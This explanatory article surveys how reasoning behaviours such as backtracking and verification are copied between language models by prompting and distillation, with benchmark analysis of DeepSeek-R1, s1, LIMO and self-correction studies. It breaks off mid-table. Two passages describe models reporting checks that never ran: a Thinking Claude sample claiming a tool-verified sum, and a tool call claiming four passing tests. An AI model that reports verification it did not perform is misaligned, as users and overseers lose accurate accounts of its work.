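# Copying reasoning behaviours between AI models by prompting and imitation

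## What reasoning behaviours are and how they are copied

A reasoning model is a language model that has learned to write out long working, called a trace, before it answers. A trace can run to thousands of tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. Much of it is indirect, with the model proposing, questioning and testing steps, and sometimes dropping them. Since late 2024, many groups have tried to give other models the same behaviours cheaply, either by asking for them in a prompt or by training on traces written by a reasoning model. The model that supplies the traces is called the teacher, and the one trained on them is the student. The student's test scores usually rise, but researchers disagree about whether it has gained an ability or mostly the appearance of one.

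### The moves in a trace

Here is an invented trace for a small problem: how many whole numbers from 1 to 100 are divisible by 3 or by 5?

| Text of the trace | Move |
|---|---|
| I need the multiples of 3, then the multiples of 5. | Setting a subgoal |
| There are 33 and 20 of them, so the answer is 53. | Ordinary step |
| Wait, I'm not sure that adding them is right. | Self-doubt |
| Try it up to 15. The numbers are 3, 5, 6, 9, 10, 12 and 15, which makes 7, but adding gives 5 + 3 = 8. | Verification |
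| So adding fails, because it counts 15 twice. Subtract the multiples of 15 instead. | Backtracking |
| There are 6 of those: 33 + 20 − 6 = 47. | Ordinary step |

Most of these labels come from *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues, 2025). It defines backtracking as explicitly revising an approach after an error comes to light, verification as systematically checking results, subgoal setting as splitting a problem into manageable steps, and backward chaining as working from the goal back to the givens. Other researchers have adopted the list, and *Your thoughts tell who you are* (2025) uses it as the standard human-made taxonomy. The list does not include self-doubt. *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently* (2026) adds a separate category, "uncertainty monitoring", for sentences that express doubt without yet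 changing the approach. The term applies to the text whether or not the model feels unsure.

These behaviours are easy to confuse. *Apriel-Reasoner* (2026) counts testing a result as verification even when the test fails, and counts only the turn to another approach as backtracking. Word counts are cruder. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) counts "wait" and "hold on" as backtracking, although a sentence such as "Wait, let me check" would be self-doubt in the scheme above. Two studies can therefore find different amounts of backtracking in the same trace.

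### How a teacher comes by them

A teacher model can develop these reasoning behaviours without anyone writing them in by hand, through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which the model tries problems and a program checks its final answers. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) describe the basic form in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. The program returns a reward of 1 if the final answer is exactly right and 0 otherwise, and training adjusts the model's weights to raise the average reward.

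The Chinese company DeepSeek described one such run in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). It took a pretrained model and had it write 16 attempts at each question. A rule-based checker scored every attempt, mainly for the right answer and also for keeping to a set format. The algorithm then compared each attempt's reward r with those of its group:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

If 4 of the 16 attempts are right, and we ignore the format reward, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so a right attempt gets +1.73 and a wrong one −0.58. The update makes the tokens of right attempts more likely and those of wrong attempts less likely. Checking isn't rewarded directly, but if attempts that contain a check are right more often, checks become more common along with right answers.

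Over the run, the model's accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Reflective words such as "mistake", "verify" and "wait" became five to seven times as frequent. "Wait" hardly occurred early on, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and spiked after step 8,000. DeepSeek interprets this as a sign that the model learns different forms of reflection at different stages. But the company doubled the maximum length of an attempt at about step 8,200, so part of the spike may come from the higher limit.

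Reinforcement learning cannot reward a reasoning behaviour that never occurs. Gandhi and colleagues gave two small models the same training on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. Qwen-2.5-3B, which already checked its work and backtracked before the training, reached about 60%, while Llama-3.2-3B, which rarely did either, reached about 30%. On this account, a teacher model first picks up its reasoning behaviours from its pretraining text, and reinforcement learning then makes them more frequent. DeepSeek's base model was trained on a lot of mathematics and code, along with web pages that contained answers written by OpenAI's models, so it may have learned partly from those models.

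### Prompting and imitation

A prompt doesn't change the second model's weights, so it can only draw on abilities the model already has. It changes which words the model is likely to write next, but only while it precedes the problem. In *Style over Substance*, Lippmann and Yang (2025) prompted GPT-4o, an OpenAI model without special reasoning training, to frame the problem, explore, verify and synthesise, and to backtrack as much as possible. They call each change of direction a pivot, and their prompt includes phrases to open one: "Wait", "Let me double-check", "What if".

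Imitation changes the student's weights. A developer collects a teacher's traces, usually discards those that end in a wrong answer, and fine-tunes the student to predict the remaining traces token by token, as DeepSeek did with six smaller models. Developers can also combine prompting with imitation. Lippmann and Yang used their prompt to make GPT-4o write traces like those of a reasoning model, then trained students on those traces.

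For a problem x and a trace with tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, the imitation loss is

L = −∑ₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

Here p is the probability the student assigns to the teacher's next token, given the problem and the teacher's trace so far. A token with probability 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the loss, and one with probability 0.01 adds about 4.6. Training reduces the sum of these terms.

Every token has the same weight in that sum, so in the trace above "Wait" counts as much as the 6 that corrects the answer. The loss has no term for whether the answer is right or whether a check tests anything. A student that writes "Wait, let me double-check. Yes, 53 is right" has matched some of the teacher's most recognisable words but not the calculation that corrects the answer.

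Even when every token has equal weight in the training loss, unexpected tokens change the model's parameters more than expected ones. *DeepSeek-R1*-style traces are full of stock phrases, and *Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation* (2025) found that phrases with little bearing on the reasoning had persistently lower probabilities than the average token, which gives them a disproportionate share in the updates. *Effective Teacher Support for Reasoning Distillation* (2026) points out that a plain average over tokens also lets the reasoning outweigh the answer. With a 5,000-token trace and a 100-token answer, the answer gets about 2% of the weight.

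There is still a decent reason to weight all tokens equally by default. Gong, Wang and colleagues (2025) explain in *VCORE* that uniform weights give an unbiased estimate of the gradient of the average loss, but leave open the problem of credit assignment, or which tokens led to the right answer. Ruan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning via Selective Critical Token Fine-Tuning*, tried to find those tokens. They took correct solutions to school word problems, swapped each token for the model's next most likely choices, and let the model finish. A token was critical if every swap led to a wrong answer. Training on critical tokens alone, often fewer than 12% of the total, brought Qwen2.5-7B to an average of 59.2% on eleven mathematics benchmarks, against 52.8% for training on all tokens. The model had written these short solutions itself, so the share of critical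 tokens could well differ in a teacher's long, winding traces.

### The chatbots that copied ChatGPT

Worries about mimicry go back to early 2023, when developers fine-tuned open models on ChatGPT's answers and some announced near parity with it. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) tested this claim using models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters and up to 150 million tokens of imitation data. Crowd workers rated about 70% of the copies' outputs as equal to or better than ChatGPT's, but benchmark results did not support these ratings. On Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, the 13-billion-parameter model's score fell from 20% to 15% after broad imitation training, while ChatGPT scored 31%.

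The copies had picked up ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the original LLaMA model did the same 13% of the time and the most heavily trained copy did so 81% of the time, about as often as ChatGPT did when asked again. The share of answers in an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%. Gudibande and colleagues concluded that open-source developers would gain more from better base models than from more imitation data.

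Narrow imitation did work, although broad imitation had not. Training on about 6,000 generated examples in the style of Natural Questions raised the same 13-billion-parameter model's score to 27%. The imitation models also became less toxic because they had copied the way ChatGPT declines requests.

Long traces reopened the question because they include the steps leading to an answer, and the model reads its earlier steps as it writes. *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* (Xiang, Snell and colleagues, 2025) presents evidence that leading models carry out something like a search within their text. If so, a student model that copies the form of the search may end up searching, which makes style and ability harder to separate than they were in 2023. Gudibande and colleagues thought that matching ChatGPT broadly would take an enormous imitation set, but the survey *Towards Reasoning Era* (2025)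 lists three later projects, s1, LIMO and RedStar, that argue against the need for large ones.

*Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words* (2026) reports that training only on flawed traces works nearly as well as the usual recipe, and concludes that students learn patterns of behaviour, with facts playing little part. This result fits both the sceptical view that students are only mimicking reasoning and the view that the pattern itself is what helps, so the dispute remains open.

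### Counting successes

Pass@1 is the chance that a single attempt at a problem is right, and pass@k the chance that at least one of k attempts is. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A base model that solves a problem 5% of the time has about a 92% chance (1 − 0.95⁵⁰) of solving it at least once in 50 attempts. A student that solves the same problem nearly every time is far more reliable, but the base model could already solve it.

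The formula applies to one problem at a time. A model that always solves 5% of the problems in a test and never solves the rest also averages 5% at pass@1, but its pass@50 is still 5%. In practice, evaluators draw n attempts, count the c correct ones and compute 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) recommends this because the simple formula gives estimates that are too low on average when used with a measured success rate. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) adds that the samples must be independent draws from the model.

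Lucky guesses are a bigger problem. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 1,024 blind guesses would have about a 64% chance of including the right one. To check for this, Yue and colleagues read the base model's traces for the hardest problems it had solved. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, 24 of 25 problems had at least one sound trace. On AIME 2024, 5 of 6 did, and one further case was ambiguous.

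AIME is also a small test. Researchers usually combine a year's two papers into one set of 30 problems, as *TeamTR* (2026) does, so each problem is worth 3.3 percentage points. Repeated runs in *Evaluation is All You Need* (2025) gave scores on AIME 2024 from 56.7% to 80.0%, a difference of seven problems. The *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (2025) found that even two averages of five runs each could differ by 5 to 10 points on AIME 2025. A three-point gain from one run, which amounts to about one problem, is therefore very weak evidence of improvement.

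### Four tests for a copied ability

Surface mimicry reproduces the words, length or layout of a teacher's reasoning without the function they serve in the teacher. One way to detect it is to compare the student's accuracy with the base model's when both use the same number of tokens. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* followed a student early in imitation training on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark. Its average output grew from 765 to 14,600 tokens while its accuracy fell from 37.5% to 14.8%. Later checkpoints wrote shorter traces and scored higher. Even if a student gains accuracy from writing traces of 14,600 tokens, it should also outperform a vote among 19 attempts by the base model, which would use about as many tokens as one such trace.

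Another test removes the copied checks and measures how much worse the model's answers become. *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* (2025) describes a verification step that would fail this test, because altering it changed the model's confidence in its answer by less than one part in a hundred billion. The paper calls such steps decorative. A single case like this should be interpreted carefully, since a genuine check that confirms a correct result may also change nothing. The removal test is most informative on traces that contain an error for the check to find.

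Success on unfamiliar problems matters because copies in 2023 improved only on questions like those in their training data. A student that has learned to check its work should also improve on subjects that its traces did not cover. Because a student may score higher simply from learning some mathematics from the traces, *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025) separates reasoning style from domain knowledge in the training data.

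The most demanding test uses problems that the base model fails to solve in many attempts. The number of attempts has to be large, because a model with a 1% success rate on a problem still has about an 8% chance of failing 256 times in a row. If a student passes the other tests but fails this one, its training has done more than teach it to mimic. It has brought out an ability that the base model had but seldom used, which researchers call elicitation.

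## Prompts that tell a model to doubt, backtrack and check

OpenAI released o1-preview, its first reasoning model, in September 2024. The company hid the model's reasoning traces from users but published a few samples. Within weeks, people were sharing prompts meant to make ordinary chat models, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, work through problems the way o1 did in those samples.

### Prompts modelled on o1

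One early prompt, which philschmid had posted on GitHub by October 2024, gives the model a budget of 20 steps and tells it to score its own progress from 0 to 1. The model should continue if the score is 0.8 or above, and seriously consider backtracking if it is below 0.5. Because the model is scoring its own work, the score helps only if the model can tell good work from bad.

The "contemplative" prompt relies more on tone. In *Contemplative LLMs*, Maharshi describes building it from o1's published samples, which contain short sentences, dead ends and repeated uses of "Alternatively, perhaps". The full text, which iamnolanhu copied as *"Contemplative reasoning" response style for LLMs like Claude and GPT-4o*, requires at least 10,000 characters of internal monologue. The model must question every assumption and backtrack often, using supplied phrases such as "Wait, that doesn't seem right...".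 The rules about when to stop contradict each other, because the model must always include a final answer but should give one only if its reasoning converges, and should otherwise keep reasoning indefinitely.

The best known of these prompts is "Thinking Claude", written by a 17-year-old. It had about 17,000 stars on GitHub by November 2026, according to Star History's *richards199999/Thinking-Claude*. It requires the model to think at length before every reply. *How a 17‑Year‑Old Prompt Turned Claude 3.5 into a Free O1‑Level AI*, on besthub.dev, lists a verification stage in which the model challenges its assumptions and looks for gaps. The article also lists fillers such as "Hmm..." and "But then again..." that make the text sound human.

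The prompt also contains sample answers for the model to follow. In a version that lumpinif (2024) merged on 30 November, one sample adds four squares, turns to a tool to verify the total, and continues "Good, the sum is indeed 236." No tool runs, because the tool's result is already written into the sample. The sample then tells the user that the calculation has been double-checked. The total is correct, but a model that copies this pattern closely could report a check it never made.

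Supporters of these prompts offered little evidence that they raised accuracy. Maharshi's post reports no benchmark, only an impression that the prompt works better on intermediate and difficult tasks, and warns that mimicking o1's thinking does not guarantee correct reasoning. 数字生命卡兹克 (2025) wrote in *17岁高中生写了个神级Prompt,直接把Claude强化成了满血o1* that Thinking Claude had brought Claude up to o1's level, citing a playable Flappy Bird and a poker game with computer opponents. Such examples show little unless Claude is also given the same requests without the prompt. Thinking Claude's own Product Hunt listing, *Thinking Claude*, makes more modest claims and attributes benchmark performance to the underlying model.

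Prompting a model to doubt its work may still help. A model predicts each token from all the text before it, so writing "Wait, that doesn't seem right" may lead it to a better line of reasoning, or away from a correct one.

### When prompted doubt helps

Suppose a model answers a question, reviews the answer once and may change it. Let a be its accuracy on the first try. It notices a wrong answer with probability d and, having noticed, fixes it with probability r. It doubts a right answer with probability f and, having doubted, replaces it with a wrong one with probability h. Accuracy after the review is then

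a(1 − fh) + (1 − a)dr

The first term counts the right answers that survive the review and the second the wrong answers that it repairs. Here are three cases with a first-try accuracy of 0.7:

| Reviewer | d | r | f | h | Accuracy afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misses most errors | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.689 |
| Catches most errors | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.5 | 0.783 |
| Doubts everything | 1 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.470 |

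In the first case, the model corrects 2.4% of all answers and spoils 3.5%, so its accuracy falls slightly. In the second, it corrects 9% and spoils 0.7%. The third model is the most self-critical and does worst, although it flags every error. A prompt to question everything can raise f as easily as d, and counting how often a model writes "wait" doesn't show which has risen.

Review helps on balance when dr/(fh) is greater than a/(1 − a). The first reviewer in the table would help a model that is right less than about 62% of the time and hurt one that is right more often, because a more accurate model has fewer wrong answers to repair and more right answers that review can spoil. At 95% accuracy, review helps only if the chance of repairing a wrong answer is more than 19 times the chance of spoiling a right one.

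The formula leaves out one possible benefit. A prompt that makes the model work more carefully from the start could raise *a* itself, even if the model's later checks do nothing.

### Self-correction in the models of 2023

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, tested what happens when a model reviews its answers without outside help. They prompted each model to answer a question, criticise its answer, and answer again in light of the criticism, for up to two rounds. Accuracy fell for all four models on every benchmark they report.

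On GSM8K, GPT-3.5's accuracy fell from 75.9% to 74.7% after two rounds. GPT-4 fell from 95.5% to 89.0%, a net loss of 13 answers in a sample of 200, and Llama-2, an open model from Meta, fell from 62.0% to 36.5%. GPT-3.5's largest drop was on CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, where its accuracy fell from 75.8% to 38.1% after one round. Huang and colleagues suggest that the wrong options often look somewhat relevant, so asking the model to find problems pushes it towards another option.

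Earlier studies had reported gains because they used the correct answers to decide when the model should stop revising. In the formula, that sets f to 0 and d to 1. When Huang and colleagues did the same, GPT-3.5's accuracy on GSM8K rose to 84.3%, which means it repaired about 35% of the wrong answers identified for it. Without that help, it was more likely to spoil a right answer than to repair a wrong one, so the main obstacle was finding the errors. *Can Language Models Perform Robust Reasoning in Chain-of-thought Prompting with Noisy Rationales?* (2024) cites similar evidence that leading models of the time could not reliably find mistakes even in simple, unambiguous cases.

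The wording of the request matters too. After one round, Llama-2 scored 43.5% on GSM8K when told to report any serious problems, but 58.0% when only asked to verify the answer and explain. Both scores are below its starting point. *Are You Sure?* (2023) found that a model's performance also fell when users challenged its answers.

Two more of Huang and colleagues' comparisons are relevant to any claim that a reasoning prompt helps. The first compares methods that use a similar amount of computation. In multi-agent debate, an earlier method, several copies of a model criticise each other's answers. With nine responses in total, debate scored 83.0% on GSM8K, while a majority vote among nine independent answers scored 88.2%. The second comparison concerns the starting prompt. A published self-correction method had raised the score from 44.0% to 67.0% on a task of writing text that includes a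 given set of concepts. When Huang and colleagues put the full requirements in the first prompt, the model scored 81.8% without self-correction, which then lowered the score to 75.1%.

*Large Language Models have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability* (2024) argued the opposite of *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*. The "yet" in the second title was sensible, because the result depends on four probabilities that can change with training.

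### Newer models

Some later reasoning models do gain from a prompt to review their work. *From Harm to Help* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) compared its own method with Self-Refine, in which the model criticises its draft and revises it for a few rounds. Two of the three models tested were ones that DeepSeek had trained on R1's traces, and the third was a small model from Alibaba's Qwen3 family. The tests included GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and two open-ended sets that GPT-4.1 graded.

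| Model | AIME 2025 | GPQA | Engineering | General |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 50.0 → 56.7 | 59.5 → 60.7 | 49.4 → 49.9 | 57.7 → 61.2 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 42.0 → 45.3 | 51.3 → 54.1 | 40.0 → 40.8 | 51.3 → 50.5 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 36.0 → 34.7 | 39.0 → 40.6 | 43.0 → 39.9 | 55.1 → 51.5 |

The largest model gained on all four tests and the smallest lost on three. The formula predicts this pattern if d and r grow with ability, but three models from two families are too few to separate the effect of size from that of training. The numbers are also noisy, because each is an average of only five runs.

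Part of the gain may come from making more attempts. On AIME 2025, a vote among three answers raised the 7-billion-parameter model's score to 46.7%, slightly above its score with Self-Refine. The same vote raised the 14-billion-parameter model's score only to 51.3%, well below its 56.7% with Self-Refine, so the review may have helped that model beyond the effect of extra attempts.

How much prompting helps also depends on the task. *What Moves the Pareto Frontier in Tool-Using Agents?* (2026) compared the accuracy and cost of several prompting methods, including voting and Reflexion, in which a model writes a critique of its attempt and tries again. Both helped substantially more on GSM8K than on tasks that needed many calls to outside tools. On those tool-use tasks, methods that sample several answers often used three to five times as many tokens for small gains.

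### A separate call for each operation

*Eliciting Reasoning in Language Models with Cognitive Tools* (Ebouky, Bartezzaghi and Rigotti, 2025) reports the strongest positive result for prompting. With its prompts, GPT-4.1's pass@1 on AIME 2024 rose from 32% to 53%, above o1-preview's score. An earlier version of the paper reported a rise from 26.7% to 43.3%, just below o1-preview's 44.6%. Those earlier scores match 8 and 13 correct answers out of 30, which suggests that each came from a single run.

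The model gets four "cognitive tools" instead of one long instruction to be thoughtful. One breaks down the question, another recalls similar solved problems, a third examines the current answer, and the last finds the first faulty step and proposes a new route from there. The main model starts on the problem and decides when to call a tool. A program then pauses the main model and runs the same model separately, with only the tool's prompt and the inputs passed to the tool. The result goes into the main model's text, and the main model continues.

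The separation is meant to reduce interference from the rest of the trace. A reviewer that sees only the question and the current answer has less text to bias it towards agreement. Ebouky and colleagues compared their tools with "cognitive prompting", an earlier method that puts a fixed list of reasoning steps in a single prompt. On a set of 50 mathematics problems, Llama-3.3-70B's score rose from 52.8% to 66.0% with the list and to 80.0% with the tools. The smaller Qwen2.5-7B went from 75.8% to 74.0% with the list, a difference of less than one problem, and to 80.0% with the tools.

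Among the open models, the larger ones also gained more on AIME 2024. Averaged over more than eight runs, Qwen2.5-32B rose from 17.2% to 32.1% and Llama-3.3-70B from 13.1% to 29.8%, while the two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters gained only 2 to 3 points.

Much of this improvement probably comes from something other than doubt. Ebouky and colleagues also tried each tool alone on the 50 problems. For three of the four open models, one of the two tools that involve no checking worked best. Llama-3.3-70B reached 79.5% with the tool that breaks down the question, compared with 78.2% with backtracking and 74.9% with the tool that examines answers. In the formula, the tools seem to raise a as well as d and r.

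The earlier version of the paper did not control for extra computation. The baseline model received the problem once, after the words "Solve the math problem", while the model with tools could call itself many times. A fair comparison would run the baseline for as many calls, or as many tokens, and take a vote among its answers.

The model with tools could also write Python code, which the program ran. In the paper's worked example, Llama-3.1-8B has to find the greatest common divisor of 3339, 2961 and 1491. Without tools, it makes a mistake in long division and answers 3. With them, it writes a short Python program that prints the correct answer, 21, so the arithmetic is already fixed when it calls the examining tool. That tool approves the answer, writes four test cases and reports that they all passed, although the transcript shows no sign that anything ran them.

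The result is good evidence that a fixed model can do much better with structured help at the time of use. It is unclear how much of GPT-4.1's 21-point gain comes from checking and how much from code and repeated attempts.

### What "Wait" triggers before any reasoning training

Ebouky and colleagues take their result as support for the view that pretraining gives models reasoning abilities that prompts can bring out. They cite earlier work that found self-reflection in the outputs of Qwen2.5 and DeepSeek-V3 base models, before any reasoning training.

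Essential AI tested this more directly in *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (2025). Its researchers planted errors in worked solutions and had models saved at different stages of pretraining continue them. The ability to recover from the errors appeared early and improved as pretraining went on. Adding "Wait," after the flawed working made explicit corrections more common. This makes sense for a model trained to continue human text, in which a correction often follows that word. A few months earlier, the s1 project had used the same word to force a fine-tuned model to keep working.

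However, tests with planted errors give a favourable picture because every solution in them is wrong, so they measure d and r but not f or h. The same "Wait" after a correct solution could prompt a model to abandon it, and abandoning correct solutions hurt GPT-4's performance in 2023.

### Worked examples in the prompt

A prompt can also show the model what to do by placing solved problems before the new one. Ordinary examples go straight to the answer, and models copy that too. Sel, Jia and Jin (2025), in *LLMs Can Plan Only If We Tell Them*, illustrate this with the Game of 24, in which a player must combine four numbers, each used once, to make 24. Given 3, 6, 6 and 11, Llama 3.1 405B subtracted 3 from 11 to get 8, multiplied that by 3, and wrote "no, wait, that's not it". The doubt was justified, because the model had already used the 3. But its final answer, (6 + 3) × 8 / 3, uses the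 3 twice and includes an 8 it wasn't given. One correct answer is (6 × 11 + 6) / 3. In this case d was high enough for the model to notice its error, but r was too low for the model to fix it.

Sel and colleagues build on Algorithm of Thoughts (AoT), a method whose examples show a whole search, including dead ends and returns to earlier states. On the Game of 24, AoT solved 71% of problems in one query, while a vote among ten ordinary step-by-step attempts solved 9%. Comparing one query with ten attempts controls for computation better than most studies of reasoning prompts do, although one search can be longer than one ordinary attempt. The game also suits self-checking, because a model can use simple arithmetic to confirm that a result is 24 and then has little reason to doubt a right answer.

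AoT+, an extension by Sel and colleagues, makes the model restate the current state of the problem at intervals, because models otherwise lose track of it partway through a plan. In Blocksworld, a planning test about rearranging stacks of blocks, GPT-4 on its own solved about 30% of problems, while people solve about 78%. The team reports that AoT+ exceeds the human score without an outside program checking the plans.

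AoT+ also replaces the human-written searches with largely random ones. Sel and colleagues build each example from one successful attempt and four failed ones, jumping between them at random and always ending with the successful steps. On the Game of 24, the model scored 70% with these examples, against 71% with examples that included human intuitions about where to look. On crosswords, it scored 54%, against 52%. The examples evidently didn't need to give good reasons for each change of direction. Seeing several paths tried and a successful ending was enough to start the model searching, guided by its own knowledge.

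More detailed examples can make a model less accurate if it can already reason. For each question in AIME 2025 and GPQA, Wang and colleagues retrieved the most similar problems from 114,000 solved by DeepSeek-R1, then put R1's full traces for them in the prompts of five reasoning models. Accuracy fell for every model on both tests. One example lowered accuracy on AIME by roughly 6 to 16%, and three lowered it by as much as 35%. Two of the models had been trained on R1's traces, so unfamiliar style can't explain the drop.

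Wang and colleagues identify two causes. The model sometimes treats the new problem as if it were the example, and it can fail to carry over the underlying strategy. Both happened in one case, where the example forbade any two people from sitting next to each other but the new problem forbade only three in a row. The model applied the example's simpler rule when it should have borrowed the method of listing the forbidden patterns.

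Wang and colleagues treat another case as a misapplied trick, but it is less clear. The example split the digits 1 to 8 into two groups with sums near 18. The new problem asked for numbers using the same digits that are divisible by 22, and the model concluded that the digits in odd and even positions must each add up to 18. That conclusion is true. The two sums total 36, so their difference is even. The difference must also be a multiple of 11 and can't exceed 16, so it must be 0. However, the copied step omitted the requirement that the last digit be even.

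In their remedy, the model first compares the two problems, then extracts the useful strategy from the example, and finally solves the new problem without seeing the old trace. On AIME 2025 this raised R1-Distill-Qwen-7B from 42.0% to 48.0% and GPT-4.1 from 34.0% to 48.0%. Adding rounds of self-refinement took the 7-billion-parameter model to 51.3%. Voting among 32 independent answers, which queried the model about as many times as self-refinement did, scored 52.0%.

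Anthropic's *Extended thinking tips* is more encouraging. It recommends giving Claude examples of how to think through a problem, and says that Claude will follow similar patterns in its own reasoning. The two positions are compatible if the example teaches a general approach. Wang and colleagues' retrieval system was designed to pick the closest match, which made it easy for a model to copy the details along with the method.

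## How few example traces are enough

Developers have trained student models to reason using as many as 800,000 samples and as few as ten. Several of the best-known experiments started from the same model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B, so their results are easier to compare than most.

### From 800,000 samples to 920

DeepSeek built the largest of these training sets. It had an intermediate version of R1 answer many questions, kept only the correct answers, and discarded traces that mixed languages or were hard to read. This produced about 600,000 reasoning samples, mostly in mathematics and programming. DeepSeek added about 200,000 samples of writing, translation and other general tasks. The whole set contains about 4.3 billion tokens.

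Six student models trained on this dataset for two or three passes, with no reinforcement learning. On AIME 2024, the smallest, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored 28.9%, compared with 9.3% for GPT-4o. The student built on Llama-3.1-8B scored 50.4%, and the one built on Qwen2.5-32B scored 72.6%. *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* (Hu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) reports that the pretrained Qwen2.5-32B scores 16.8% before any such training.

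DeepSeek also trained Qwen2.5-32B by reinforcement learning without a teacher. Over more than 10,000 steps, the model made over five million attempts at problems, but it scored only 47.0% on AIME 2024 and 40.2% on LiveCodeBench, where the imitation student scored 57.2%. This shows that a small model gains more from imitating a strong teacher than from its own reinforcement learning. But the comparison leaves out the teacher's own training, which included reinforcement learning on a model with about 20 times as many parameters. *DeepSeek-R1* concludes that further progress may still require larger-scale reinforcement learning.

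Hu and colleagues used far fewer traces. They had R1 answer all 920 AIME problems from 1983 to 2023 once each and kept every answer, including the roughly 15% that were wrong. Training on these traces raised the pretrained Qwen2.5-32B's score on AIME 2024 from 16.8% to 61.2%. Three open models that other groups had trained from the same base by reinforcement learning, on 8,000 to 57,000 problems, scored between 27.3% and 50.6%. The model trained on R1's traces also improved from 34.9% to 60.0% on the science questions in GPQA, although all its training problems were mathematics.

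The student's answers to AIME problems grew from about 1,150 tokens to 14,000, so some of the gain could come from length alone. However, when the base model made eight attempts per problem, it got at least one right on only 46.9% of problems, which is below the student's accuracy on a single attempt. The base model would need twelve attempts to match the student's token count.

Hu and colleagues then blocked the student from writing "wait", "maybe", "alternatively", "but" and similar words. Its AIME 2024 score fell to 50.3%, still three times the base model's. They used GPT-4o to count the moves in each answer, and attempts at a new approach and reflections on earlier steps fell from about 15 per answer to 9. In one example, the student switched to Chinese to express the same doubts. If the student had learned only the English words, blocking them would have removed the moves too. The drop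 in accuracy is harder to interpret, because banning "but" also makes ordinary sentences harder to write.

### s1 and the word "Wait"

In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) selected their traces much more carefully. They collected 59,029 questions and had one of Google's Gemini reasoning models answer them. They removed badly formatted samples and any question that a 7- or 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model could solve. From the rest they drew 1,000 questions across 50 subject areas, favouring those with long traces. Their student was Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which Alibaba had already trained to follow instructions. After 26 minutes of training on 16 GPUs, its score on AIME 2024 rose from 26.7% to 50.0%.

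Training on 1,000 random traces of similar quality gave 36.7%. Training on all 59,000 gave 53.3%, solving one more problem than training on the selected set. A thousand traces were therefore enough for training, but selecting them required a much larger pool. Only 53.6% of the selected traces ended in a correct answer.

At test time, Muennighoff and colleagues added a technique they call budget forcing:

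1. The student writes its trace until it produces the special token that ends its thinking.
2. The program running the student discards that token and writes "Wait" instead.
3. The student continues from there, with its whole trace and the new word as context.
4. After a set number of these interruptions, the program lets the student stop and answer.

The program can also insert the ending token when a trace gets too long, which makes the student give its best answer so far. In one example, the student counts two r's in "raspberry" and tries to stop. After the program adds "Wait", the student rereads the question, counts again and finds three.

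Budget forcing raised the AIME 2024 score from 50.0% to 53.3% with two interruptions and to 56.7% with four, a gain of two problems. On AIME 2025, four interruptions raised the score from 26.7% to 36.7%, a gain of three problems. Improvement levelled off at six interruptions, and Muennighoff and colleagues warn that too many can make the student repeat itself in a loop. Replacing "Wait" with "Hmm", "Alternatively" or no word at all left the AIME 2024 score at 50.0% with two interruptions, so the evidence that "Wait" works better is a difference of one problem on that test.

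A week after releasing s1, the team replaced Gemini's traces with R1's for the same 1,000 questions. The new student, s1.1, scored 56.7% on AIME 2024 and 50.0% on AIME 2025 without budget forcing. Adding "Wait" once or twice changed neither score, though adding it twice raised the GPQA score from 60.6% to 63.6%. The AIME scores may not have changed because the student had already learned from R1's traces to keep checking before it stops.

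*Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) tested up to 12 interruptions on DeepSeek's student models and Qwen3 models, and concluded that test-time scaling doesn't yet work for tasks that depend on factual knowledge. Rechecking can't supply a fact that the model never learned, though it can fix errors such as a miscount.

### LIMO and the choice of problems

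In *LIMO*, Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025) started with tens of millions of problems and kept 817 that even strong reasoning models often got wrong. They collected solutions from people and several models, including R1, and selected those with clear steps and frequent checks. Fine-tuning on these solutions raised Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct's score from 16.5% to 57.1% on AIME 2024, and from 48.2% to 73.4% on China's graduate entrance examination, although the training set contained no problems in Chinese.

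The s1 team had measured the same starting model at 26.7%, but it ran each problem once, while Ye and colleagues averaged 16 runs. The two starting scores differ by ten points, which is a reason not to read much into small differences between these projects.

Ye and colleagues also compared sets of 500 R1 traces that differed only in the difficulty of the problems. A student trained on traces from past AIME problems scored 51.5% on AIME 2024, about 16 points more than one trained on traces from easy problems. The teacher probably backtracks and checks more on hard problems, so each trace contains more of the behaviour the student is meant to copy.

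All five students below come from Qwen2.5-32B or its instruction-tuned version. The AIME 2025 scores for DeepSeek's student and LIMO come from the appendix to *s1*.

| Training set | Teacher | Samples | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *DeepSeek-R1* | R1 (intermediate version) | 804,745 | 72.6 | 49.6 |
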